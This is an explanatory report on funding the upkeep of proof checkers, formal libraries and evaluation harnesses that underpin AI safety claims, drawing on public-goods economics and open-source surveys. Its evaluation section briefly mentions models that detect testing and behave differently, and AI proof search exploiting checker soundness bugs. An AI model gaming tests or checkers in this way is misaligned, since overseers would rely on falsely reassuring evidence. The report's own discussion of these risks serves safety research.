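# Who pays to maintain the verification software behind AI safety claims

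## The software behind AI safety claims and the work of maintaining it

An *assurance claim* is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or something it produced, meets a safety requirement, together with the evidence for it. Some of these claims rest on mathematical proofs that a computer has checked. Many more rest on tests in which evaluators set a model a dangerous task and record whether it succeeds. Both kinds of evidence depend on software that many organisations share. Much of this software is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and alter it for free, but it needs constant work that somebody has to pay for or do unpaid.

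A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples. Until recently, using them took specialist skill and patience. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had taken 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. No one can read a proof that long, so confidence in it depends on the software that checks it.

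### From a claim about a program down to the checker

One kind of claim is that a program cannot violate some property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives a recent example, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim covers only 239 entry points into those libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

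This claim depends on a *specification*, the formal statement that the proof must establish. The project converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random or malformed input, into specifications, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof itself is about 180 million lines of Rocq. Proofs usually cite a *formal library*, a shared collection of machine-checked definitions and theorems. Mathlib, the main one for Lean, holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count. The *kernel*, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, then checks every step.

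A proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler, which turns the source into machine instructions and may have bugs of its own. Anthropic and the security firm Zellic have avoided this problem by proving things about the machine instructions directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the smaller amount of trusted software as a main reason. These proofs depend on the mathematical model of the processor being right, instead of the compiler. Amazon took another route for Cedar, its language for access permissions. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, says in a talk that Amazon's engineers keep a model of Cedar in Lean beside the production code in Rust, and run about 100 million random tests a night to check that the two agree, rather than proving it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

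Careful projects publish such assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed one "formally verified" claim about the SP1 virtual machine and listed its assumptions. The claim relies on Lean's kernel, the step that extracted the code into Lean, and a hand translation of the official RISC-V specification all being correct. It also relies on several less common assumptions, including memory consistency.

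### What a kernel checks, and what it cannot

A very small Lean file shows where the kernel's work ends:

```
def pay (balance amount : Nat) : Nat := balance - amount

theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ pay balance amount := Nat.zero_le _
```

The first line defines a payment as subtracting the amount from the balance. The theorem states that the new balance is never below zero. The proof, `Nat.zero_le _`, cites a library theorem that every natural number is at least zero. The kernel accepts the proof after checking that the cited theorem, applied to the new balance, matches the statement.

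But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 minus 80 is 0. A customer with 50 in the account can pay out 80 and the theorem remains true, even though the programmer meant it to rule out payments larger than the balance. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) calls such subtraction a common mistake and describes a prototype tool that warns about it. The kernel gives no warning, because the proof is correct. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

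A false specification does less harm than a weak one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and three zeros satisfy the equation. Nobody can prove it, so the mistake is found as soon as somebody tries. A true statement that is weaker than intended can be proved without anyone noticing the mistake. Of 290 results that the AI company OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

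Real specifications also draw on many definitions. In one AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. No program does this checking. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, Mathlib's maintainers have done it for famous theorems by reading the definitions themselves.

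Software can guard against a different danger, a proof that tricks the checker. An *independent checker* is a separately written program that rechecks proofs exported from a proof assistant. Lean now ships with several, including two verified checkers, which have machine-checked proofs of their own correctness. The Lean manual advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and to run them through a tool named comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that contains only the statement to be proved. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox (a sealed environment) and exports it. It checks that the statement and its definitions match those in the trusted file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms (statements accepted without proof), then passes the proof to the kernels. Trusting the result still means assuming that Lean's logic is sound,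 that comparator and its sandbox work, that no single bug affects every checker, and that the person who wrote the statement made no mistake.

If a kernel accepts even one proof of a false statement, its acceptance of any other proof guarantees nothing. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1. The library already holds a proof that 0 ≠ 1, and in Lean's logic, as in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. One more line can then prove that a given program never leaks a password, or that it does. Valid proofs remain valid, but the kernel's acceptance no longer distinguishes them from worthless ones. Such a fault is called a *soundness bug*, and Lean's kernel had one in 2026. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on one, but an AI system searching for anything the checker will accept may well find it.

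*Metatheory* is the mathematics showing that a proof assistant's logic is consistent and that its checker follows that logic. For logics like Lean's, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate one such logic into standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinities. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also produce a contradiction in the extended set theory.

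### From a claim about a model down to the test

The other common kind of claim is that a model fails at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network. Testing this claim starts with a set of tasks, perhaps a few dozen practice networks. An *evaluation harness* is the software that gives the model the tasks and scores the results. It passes the model's commands to a sandbox, a sealed computer environment where the model can do no damage, and limits the time and cost of each run. A scorer decides whether each attempt succeeded, for instance by looking for a secret string that only a successful intruder could have read.

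Evaluators then use statistics to turn the attempts into a claim. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 100 straight failures, the success rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, which may be far too high when a user can try a thousand times.

Faults in this chain tend to make the model look safer than it is. If a tool inside the sandbox is broken, the model fails the task. If the harness cuts an attempt short, or the scorer does not recognise an unusual but correct answer, the model is recorded as failing. The report then shows a reassuringly low score. Most breakages in a proof assistant are easy to notice because the proof stops compiling, but a broken evaluation can produce the same low score as a working evaluation of a safe model.

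### How much of AI safety rests on proof

Some researchers want to apply formal verification to AI systems themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can give a sound upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

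They argue first that the usual practice is weak. Developers in 2024 relied on independent testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Testers miss problems, and although OpenAI had its model evaluated for months before release, users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day. Testing also depends on inputs that resemble those the system will receive in use, and this fails if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, like a drug without them.

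The best-known reply is that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers lie in the real world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance landing on Mars as the example. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail through its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Predicting whether a DNA sequence could harm people is even harder, since a leading simulation in 2022 covered just 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. In another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a speaker who maintained a widely used testing library adds that even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. The speaker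 also argues that if a proof relies on a world model, somebody must still show that the model is accurate, but wants proofs as one method among several.

Dickson had criticized joint proposals by Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems for verification from the start. He aimed to secure software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, a narrower goal than some readers had thought. Another commenter pointed out that one can prove a program resists a large class of attacks, but proving that it will never harm another machine on the internet would require specifying every way that machine could be harmed.

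Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, with cheap verified software to follow. That has largely happened, so the old objection that proofs cost too much is now much weaker for ordinary software. The objections about the physical world and model parameters are as strong as before. Anthropic's proofs cover software libraries, not what Claude will do when somebody asks it for help with a pathogen, and claims about such behavior still rest almost entirely on evaluations. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about formal verification, points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Proof therefore supports a small but growing share of AI safety claims, mostly about the software around a model. The dispute has limited bearing on upkeep, because evaluation harnesses need maintenance just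 as kernels do.

### Why the work never ends

*Maintenance* is the continuing work of fixing faults in existing software, reviewing changes, keeping it compatible with everything it depends on, documenting it and answering users. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis already observed in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020), when Mathlib was young, that most large formal libraries depended on expert users who gave them a great deal of time. Mathlib had 1.9 million lines of code when Baanen and colleagues described it in 2025, and 2.5 million by October 2026.

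A finished proof can stop working because its file refers to names, definitions and automatic procedures in Lean and its library, which other people keep changing. Baanen and colleagues describe a typical failure. A proof calls a general simplifying procedure and then rewrites what is left in one specific way. Later someone adds a useful new rule to the simplifier, and it now goes a little further. The rewriting step then has nothing to rewrite, so the proof fails even though every theorem involved is still true.

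New versions of Lean appear every month. The largest change so far, from Lean 3 to Lean 4, broke compatibility altogether, and volunteers and staff spent ten months moving about a million lines of Mathlib to Lean 4. To save time, they left notes on awkward spots to revisit. There were well over 5,000 of these notes by summer 2023, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

An upgrade can also change which axioms Lean lists for a proof. Lean users can display the axioms a theorem relies on, and auditors check that list. Some proofs rely on calculations done by compiled code, so the compiler must also be correct. According to the Lean manual, every such proof listed an axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler` up to version 4.28.0. Since 4.29.0, the standard tools for these proofs have created a separate axiom for each calculation instead. A script that searched only for the old name would now pass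 proofs that it used to flag.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* measures both effects on a small scale. The website, whose content AI agents write, ran 26 of its own Lean files, unchanged, under six successive releases. By version 4.36.0, two files no longer compiled, and Lean reported that eight theorems in three others used an axiom that the site had said they did not use. Lean's developers had removed an internal fact about equality of numbers, so the search procedure reached the same conclusion another way, using the extra axiom. No theorem had become false, and after repairs six kernels accepted all 26 files. The sample is tiny and the site chose it, but none of the files imports an outside library, so they had less to break than most.

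The obvious defence is to record the exact version of Lean that a proof was written for and keep using it, but only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions did so. A proof tied to an old release also keeps that release's kernel, including any soundness bug that developers have since fixed, and cannot easily use newer parts of the library. Evaluations age similarly. Their tasks depend on particular versions of operating systems and tools, and model providers change the interfaces that harnesses use to reach their models, so the same model can later get a different score.

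AI can do some of this work, but it also creates more of it. The agents behind the 26 files repaired both broken ones without altering a statement. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company's AI produced a proof about sphere packing that a team of mathematicians was already formalising. The team found that cleaning up the generated code wasn't worth the trouble, so they discarded it and redid the work with AI help of their own. Just rechecking Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exhausted the memory of the Xena author's computer, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

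A human reviewer has to approve code that is meant to last. In 2025 Mathlib had about 1,500 open proposed changes and around 30 maintainers who could approve them. Most maintainers also had teaching, administrative or supervision duties, and many of the library's contributors were volunteers or worked on it as a side project.

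## Why shared software is underfunded in economic theory

Economists have long studied why people who all want something can still fail to pay for it. Their theory fits a proof checker well and predicts who will pay for its upkeep and which parts of that upkeep they will fund.

### How much upkeep is worth paying for

A *public good* is something that is hard to stop people from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is the usual example. The second half of the definition comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes him as writing that one person's use "leads to no subtractions" from anybody else's.

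An open-source kernel fits this description. A company can check a million proofs with it without leaving any less for everyone else, and the licence lets anybody download it for free. A repair is a public good too, because every user who upgrades gets it. But heavy users can exhaust the maintainers, whose time is limited. An hour that a reviewer spends on one proposed change to Mathlib can't be spent on the other 1,500 or so.

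*Free-riding* means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. It need not involve bad faith, since most people who download a free program are never billed for it.

For an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer keeps buying until another loaf is no longer worth its price. All users of a public good share the same unit, so what matters is whether that unit is worth its cost to all of them together. Samuelson's condition says that the amount is right when the users' marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost:

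```
MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC
```

Here MB₁ is what the first user would give up for one more unit, and MC is what that unit costs. In the lecture notes *Allocation and Distribution*, Bergstrom (2002) credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with reaching the same condition before Samuelson's 1954 article.

Suppose one more reviewer would cost $200,000 a year and be worth $30,000 a year to each of ten users. The total benefit is $300,000, so the users as a group should hire the reviewer. But voluntary payment falls short because each user, deciding alone, weighs only their own $30,000 benefit against the $200,000 cost and hires nobody.

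The size of the funding shortfall for shared software is hard to measure. How much people would pay for a public good usually depends on their wealth, and Bergstrom shows that the right amount of the good is independent of how wealth is distributed only for certain kinds of preferences. Users also have a reason to understate their benefit if they expect to be charged in proportion to it. Calling Lean's kernel underfunded therefore means comparing its budget with an amount nobody has observed, because there is no record of what the kernel is worth to each company that relies on it.

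### When one user pays for everybody

Suppose maintaining a proof checker costs $3 million a year and is worth $1 million a year to each of ten users. Together they would get $10 million of benefit for $3 million. But any user who paid alone would lose $2 million, and each would do best if the others paid, so without some agreement nobody pays for the maintenance.

If one of the ten gains $4 million instead, that user pays the whole $3 million and comes out $1 million ahead, and the other nine receive $9 million of benefit without paying. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) calls this a *privileged group*, one in which at least one member would provide the good even if they had to bear the full cost. A member will do so if their share of the total benefit exceeds the cost as a share of that benefit. Here the large user receives 31% of the benefit (4/13), and the cost is 23%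 of it (3/13). In the original case, each user received 10% of the benefit and the cost was 30% of it.

Olson called this a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. The large user could threaten to cut its spending unless the others contributed, but the threat is weak because the large user would lose the most by carrying it out.

Even a privileged group gets too little upkeep. Suppose another $1 million of upkeep would be worth $600,000 to the large user and $150,000 to each of the others. The total benefit is $1.95 million, so the work is worth doing, but it is not worth $1 million to any single user. The small users already have more upkeep than they would have bought on their own, so they have no reason to buy more.

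The large user also decides what its $3 million buys. Upkeep includes many jobs, and a company that checks millions of machine-written proofs may pay for speed, while an auditor who has to read specifications would rather have better documentation. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) shows that when there are several public goods, voluntary giving typically produces the wrong mix as well as too little. Assurance claims raise a further concern, because a lab that pays for a checker gains some say over the software used to check its own proofs. Still, some of what a large user wants helps everybody, most clearly repairs to soundness bugs.

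Ten equal users could still fund the software. Any four of them could pay $750,000 each and come out $250,000 ahead, though each user would rather be one of the six who pay nothing. Olson calls this an *intermediate* group, where no member will pay alone but there are few enough members to notice who is contributing. Such a group may or may not get the software funded, and it needs some coordination to do so.

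Olson argued that a pledge drive, in which the work goes ahead only if nearly everybody signs, does not solve the funding problem. If the drive can succeed without one user's signature, that user can let the others pay, and if it needs every signature, any user can hold out for a bribe.

With 10,000 users who each gain $1,000 a year, the total benefit is still $10 million, but nobody would notice a missing contribution, and organising everyone costs much more. Olson calls this a *latent* group. Its members will pay only if they have a *selective incentive*, a reward for those who contribute or a penalty for those who do not. A software project might offer paying members technical support or a seat on a steering committee.

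Proof assistants are used by a few large companies and by thousands of mathematicians, students and small firms. Olson's theory predicts that the companies will pay most of the cost if any one of them gains enough from the software. Amazon is an obvious candidate, since it uses Lean for its own products and has given money to it.

### When one gift displaces another

Suppose a foundation gives $3 million a year to maintain the checker. In the case of ten equal users, nobody was paying, so the gift adds $3 million of upkeep a year. In the case with one large user, that company can now stop paying, so the gift saves it $3 million a year and adds no upkeep.

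The best-known general result on this is in *On the private provision of public goods*, where Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) show that redistributing wealth only among people who already contribute to a public good leaves its total supply unchanged, provided nobody loses more than they were giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) review the later work in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* and credit Peter Warr with the first version, from 1983.

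Suppose two companies each have $6 million to divide between their own projects and shared upkeep, and each adjusts its contribution until the money it keeps equals the total both spend on upkeep. Each gives $2 million, so upkeep gets $4 million and each company keeps $4 million. If $1 million moves from company A to company B, A cuts its contribution to $1 million and B raises its contribution to $3 million, so upkeep still gets $4 million and each company still keeps $4 million. If $3 million moves instead, A has only $3 million left and stops contributing. B has $9 million and gives half of it, so upkeep rises to $4.5 million. Total upkeep changes in this case because the transfer leaves B as the only contributor.

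Public money can fail to raise total funding in the same way. If a government taxes each company $500,000 and spends the $1 million on upkeep, each company cuts its gift by $500,000 and the total stays at $4 million. If a foundation instead brings in $1 million from outside, the companies cut their gifts to about $1.67 million each and the total rises to $4.33 million. In effect, two-thirds of the foundation's money has gone to the companies' own projects.

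This model does a poor job of describing how people give. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, lists three findings that have puzzled economists for 30 years: many people contribute to public goods, they contribute a lot, and government money does not displace private gifts dollar for dollar. The standard model instead implies that only the richest gives when there are many potential contributors, a result Faias and colleagues attribute to James Andreoni. Chung's explanation is that people care about different public goods. If a company cares about a checker's speed and a foundation pays for the checker's documentation, the company has less reason to cut its own contribution.

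A gift can also attract others. Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, notes that when donors cannot easily judge quality, one funder's money can signal it. That seems plausible for proof checkers, which few company executives could assess. Matching is another way to limit displacement. If a foundation matches each dollar that a company gives, a $200,000 reviewer costs the company only $100,000. According to Faias and colleagues, small matching grants make everybody better off when all users already contribute, and may do so when some do not.

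### When rewards follow measurement

So far the theory has treated upkeep as something a company either buys or does not. But companies also choose how their staff spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard account of this choice. It models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for measured work makes the worker try harder, but it also draws attention away from everything else. In one example close to software upkeep, factory workers paid a fixed sum per piece may neglect or abuse the machines they share.

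A small example shows how this works. An engineer divides the week between proving new theorems, which a program can count, and reviewing changes to a shared library, which no program can judge well. The engineer enjoys both, and the first hour of either is worth $30 to them in interest alone. Each further hour of one job makes the next hour of that job $1 more tiring and the next hour of the other 50 cents more tiring. With a bonus of *b* dollars per hour of proving, the engineer chooses *p* hours of proving and *u* hours of upkeep so that

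```
p + u/2 = 30 + b
u + p/2 = 30
```

The left side of each line is the burden of one more hour of work, and the right side is what the engineer gains from it. Suppose an hour of proving is worth $100 to the employer and an hour of upkeep $300.

| Bonus per hour of proving | Hours of proving | Hours of upkeep | Value of the week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $8,000 |
| $6 | 28 | 16 | $7,600 |
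| $15 | 40 | 10 | $7,000 |
| $30 | 60 | 0 | $6,000 |

As the bonus grows, the engineer works longer hours, but the work is worth less. A manager who counted only theorems would think the bonus had tripled output.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, leaving out a correction for risk, the best bonus is the value of an hour of measured work minus the value of an hour of unmeasured work times a factor for how much the two compete. Here measured work is worth $100 an hour, upkeep is worth $300, and the factor is one half, so the formula gives 100 − 300 × 0.5, or −50, and the employer should pay no bonus. If upkeep were worth $180 an hour, the best bonus would be $10. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the two kinds of work compete completely for the same attention and the unmeasured work is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other task well and the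 worker does not mind risk.

An AI lab faces a choice like the engineer's. *Automatically gradable work* is work whose success a program can judge, such as a new proof, which the kernel either accepts or rejects. A person has to judge whether a definition matches what its authors meant, or whether a library will still be usable in five years, and that judgment may never produce a number. Researchers whose careers depend on headline results will tend to prefer the gradable work, and so will the lab as a whole if investors and customers reward it for those results. Labs can also train AI systems to do gradable work at scale, which makes it even cheaper.

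The model predicts that labs will neglect work that is hard to measure, such as review, design, documentation and checking specifications. It gives no reason for them to neglect repairing proofs that break when Lean is updated, because a program can check whether a repair compiles. Labs may well automate those repairs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can do better by putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A lab could therefore hire full-time maintainers on fixed salaries, or pay an outside organisation to employ them. According to Balmaceda's *Job Design and Incentives* (2011), such narrow jobs are less necessary when moral standards motivate the staff. Many people who maintain formal libraries already do it without pay.

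Ownership is another remedy, but it is less useful for open-source libraries. A contractor who owns a machine looks after it to preserve its value. No user of an open-source library owns the library's future value, so this motive is mostly absent.

### Why companies may pay anyway

Companies have put a great deal of work into open-source software. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole say that existing theory can explain much of this, although an economist will at first find it startling. For instance, programmers can show their skill to future employers through code that anyone can read. This probably gives them more reason to build an impressive new feature than to spend a year carefully reviewing code.

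A company may also sell something that depends on the shared software. Economists call two products *complements* if improving one increases demand for the other. If a more trustworthy proof checker would bring a company $4 million in extra profit from its verification service, the company has a good reason to spend $3 million on the checker. This mostly fits Olson's argument, because it explains why a user might gain $4 million from the software, but it counts against the idea that companies will always wait for somebody else to pay.

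Companies may hesitate to improve shared software because the improvements also help their rivals. Henkel (2006), in *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, studied companies that build the Linux operating system into devices and voluntarily share their code, sometimes with competitors. In Henkel's model, two competing companies need the same two complementary technologies, but each company needs a different one more. Each then has a reason to improve the technology it needs more, and sharing lets it use its rival's work on the other. AI labs could be in a similar position if one cared most about a checker's speed and another about its library. The argument is weaker if all the labs want the same improvements.

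Some benefits of contributing go only to the contributor. Engineers who work on a kernel learn how it behaves and can fix their employer's problems sooner. Their employer may also gain influence over which features come next. These benefits are selective incentives in Olson's sense. Suppose an engineer who costs $300,000 does upkeep worth $100,000 to the company but brings back knowledge worth $250,000. The company should pay for the engineer even though the upkeep alone would not justify the expense, and even if other donors are already generous.

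Finally, keeping changes private can be expensive. Suppose a company has changed a proof checker to suit its own needs and hasn't shared the changes. Adapting them to each of Lean's monthly releases might cost $400,000 a year. Getting them into the shared version might cost $250,000 once, after which the project's maintainers would look after them. The company would save money from the first year, so self-interest alone is reason enough to contribute. But the maintainers would have more code to look after, perhaps $50,000 worth of work a year, and the company has no similar reason to pay for that. This argument explains why companies contribute code much better than it explains why they would pay people to review it.

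### What each account predicts

| Account | Who pays | For what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding among many small users | Almost nobody | Very little | Only if contributors get something that others do not |
| Privileged group | The user with most to gain | The parts that this user needs | While its own benefit exceeds the whole cost |
| Donor displacement | Existing donors, but less than before | The same total, or slightly more | After another donor arrives |
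| Multitask model | Labs that earn strong rewards for measured results | Work that a program can grade, including some upkeep | While those rewards last |
| Complementary products | Companies that sell something built on the software | The parts that their products use | While the product is profitable |
| Expertise and influence | Companies that lend their own staff | Work that teaches them something or gives them a say | Even when others already pay |
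| Cost of a private copy | Companies with their own altered versions | Merging their own changes | When frequent releases make private changes expensive |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a single large corporate donor would fit at least three of them. The company's response to a new donor helps to distinguish them. It would be expected to cut back if it was paying only because nobody else would, but to keep paying if it wanted expertise or influence.

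Examining a lab's private software is one way to tell free-riding from the multitask problem. Free-riding cannot explain why a lab neglects a tool that only it uses, since the lab gets the whole benefit of maintaining it. If strong rewards for measured results are the cause, the lab should neglect reviewing and documentation in its private tools as well. In shared software, free-riding alone should reduce effort on all kinds of upkeep that are equally useful to the lab, while the multitask model predicts plenty of effort on repairs that a program can check and little on decisions that need a person.

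## What surveys and past failures show about open-source maintenance

Theory predicts that shared software will get too little maintenance, but not how large the shortfall will be. The best data on its size come from open source in general, where researchers have estimated the software's monetary value and surveyed companies and maintainers about who pays for its upkeep. People cite a few famous failures more often than these data.

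### What the software is worth

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, is the source of the most quoted figures. According to The Decoder's *Study*, they combined a dataset of the open-source code that companies build into their products with one of the code that company websites send to visitors. They estimate that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses, they estimate the cost would be $8.8 trillion, over 2,000 times as much. Total spending on software in 2020 was about $3.4 trillion.

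The totals differ because the second counts the cost of writing a package once for every company that uses it. A package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $1 million to the first total and $2 billion to the second. The second total is meant to estimate Samuelson's sum of everybody's benefits, but it is probably too high, because a company that lost a free package would seldom write its own.

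Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if open source vanished, some company would write each package once and sell it to the rest. An appendix to the working paper also does the calculation this way and gets $177 million. Whitacre concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra without open source. That seems too strong, since $177 million is less than a twentieth of the estimated cost of writing the code, and sellers with so little revenue could not afford to write it. The choice of method matters far more than the data. Even within the main method, the value to users ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on the assumptions, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. Both sides had interests to declare. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source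 projects and is funded partly by company memberships, sponsored the working paper, and Whitacre worked for the software company Sentry.

None of these figures measures upkeep. The rewriting cost rests on COCOMO II, a standard formula that turns lines of code into labour. With its default settings it is roughly

```
person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.1
```

An estimate based on line count puts Mathlib's 2.5 million lines at about 16,000 person-months, or 1,300 person-years. The estimate would be the same if all of Mathlib's maintainers resigned. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) criticises line counts for leaving out maintenance and all non-technical work. A high valuation shows that a lot depends on the software, but it isn't evidence that anybody is neglecting it.

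The working paper's finding about developers is more useful here. About 3,000 developers, 5% of the total, account for more than 93% of the rewriting cost and 96% of the value to users. Their share is this large mainly because each contributes to many projects, not because a few projects are enormously valuable. Whitacre accepts this part of the paper, and had previously guessed that sustaining open source would take ten times as many engineers.

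### Which packages everybody uses

Census II, one of the working paper's two datasets, identifies more than a thousand of the most widely deployed open-source application libraries. The Linux Foundation (2022) published it with Harvard researchers, using data from firms that scan their customers' code for security and licensing problems. In one part of the analysis, 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages. Census III, published in December 2024, used a larger sample of more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies and again found that a handful of people write most of the code in many popular packages.

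Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) reports a rougher count for the tools underneath such libraries. A Reddit user checked who wrote every change to 23 projects, including the command shell bash and the compression tool xz, and found that 11 of the projects rely on one or two people. This amateur count covers only projects the user picked, and it measures who writes changes, which is not quite the same as who reviews them.

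Neither count is likely to include verification software. The censuses record code that companies ship inside their applications, and a company that checks a proof in Lean does not normally ship Lean to its customers. A funder who works from such lists of critical packages could therefore overlook a proof checker even if it matters a great deal to assurance claims.

### What organisations spend

Carter and Woodward (2024), in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, call organisations' actual investment in open source an opaque subject, and introduce a survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard that tried to measure it. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. Between June and October 2024, 501 people answered at least some of the survey's 47 questions, and 159 of them gave enough information to put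 a value on their organisation's support. Those 159 organisations contributed a total of $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' time.

The typical organisation contributes much less than that total suggests. The median organisation gave $345,600 of labour, equal to four full-time developers, and the median cash contribution was $175,000. A single respondent supplied about 43% of all the labour in the survey, the equivalent of 7,200 full-time developers at the assumed wage of $45 an hour. The estimates also depend on which survey questions they are based on. Most of the labour figure comes from multiplying the number of employees who do open-source work by the share of their time they spend on it. Only 47 organisations gave usable answers when asked directly for hours, and their labour came to $9 million.

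To estimate the worldwide figure, Boysel and colleagues resampled these answers to match the mix of large and small contributors in public GitHub code. Their estimate was $7.7 billion a year, with a plausible range of $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion. The respondents were not a random sample. More than four-fifths came through Linux Foundation or GitHub channels, and most worked for technology companies in North America or Europe. The resampling corrects for the size of contributors but does little to account for organisations that give nothing and never saw the survey.

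By these estimates, organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source, which is more than it would cost to write all the widely used packages from scratch. The two figures cover different software, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that any shortage of labour is in particular projects or kinds of work rather than in open source as a whole.

When organisations in the survey listed the code contributions they make, new features and bug reports each accounted for 19% of the answers, general maintenance for 18% and security audits for 6%. Companies therefore pay for more than new features. Maintainers may see it differently. One respondent, whose organisation had written several popular tools, said that funders "like to pay for new features but not closing issues and basic maintenance". The survey figures and this comment can both be right if companies mostly maintain the parts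 they use themselves, as Olson's theory would predict of a large user.

In a newer survey, the Linux Foundation asked organisations whether contributing to open source pays. Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, summarises the 567 responses from November 2025. About 72% of the organisations contribute something, and they report $2.50 of benefit for each dollar they put in, or $4.80 for contributions to foundations. The respondents estimated these benefits themselves, and the Linux Foundation seeks contributions. Some 45% of organisations keep their own altered versions of open-source components, and each version takes about 60 hours of work per release. These figures are more believable because companies can count the versions and hours. With monthly releases like Lean's, one altered version would take about 720 hours a year, which is a real incentive to give changes back.

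### Whether maintainers get paid

The best-known survey of maintainers comes from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers and sells the resulting assurances to businesses. More than 400 maintainers answered in mid-2024. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023. Another 24% earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% earned most or all of it that way.

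*Why the Open Source Maintainer Crisis Became a Boardroom Emergency* (Wondrasek, 2026) presents the survey's finding that 60% of maintainers describe themselves as unpaid as a fact about open-source maintainers everywhere. But that figure includes the 16% of respondents who said they did not want payment. When the same survey asked where maintainers' income came from and let them choose several answers, only 47% said they received nothing (Grams, *Who's paying the maintainers?*). Some people who get a few dollars a month evidently still think of themselves as unpaid.

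| Source of maintenance income | Share of maintainers |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Donation programmes such as GitHub Sponsors | 25% |
| An employer, as an explicit part of the job | 24% |
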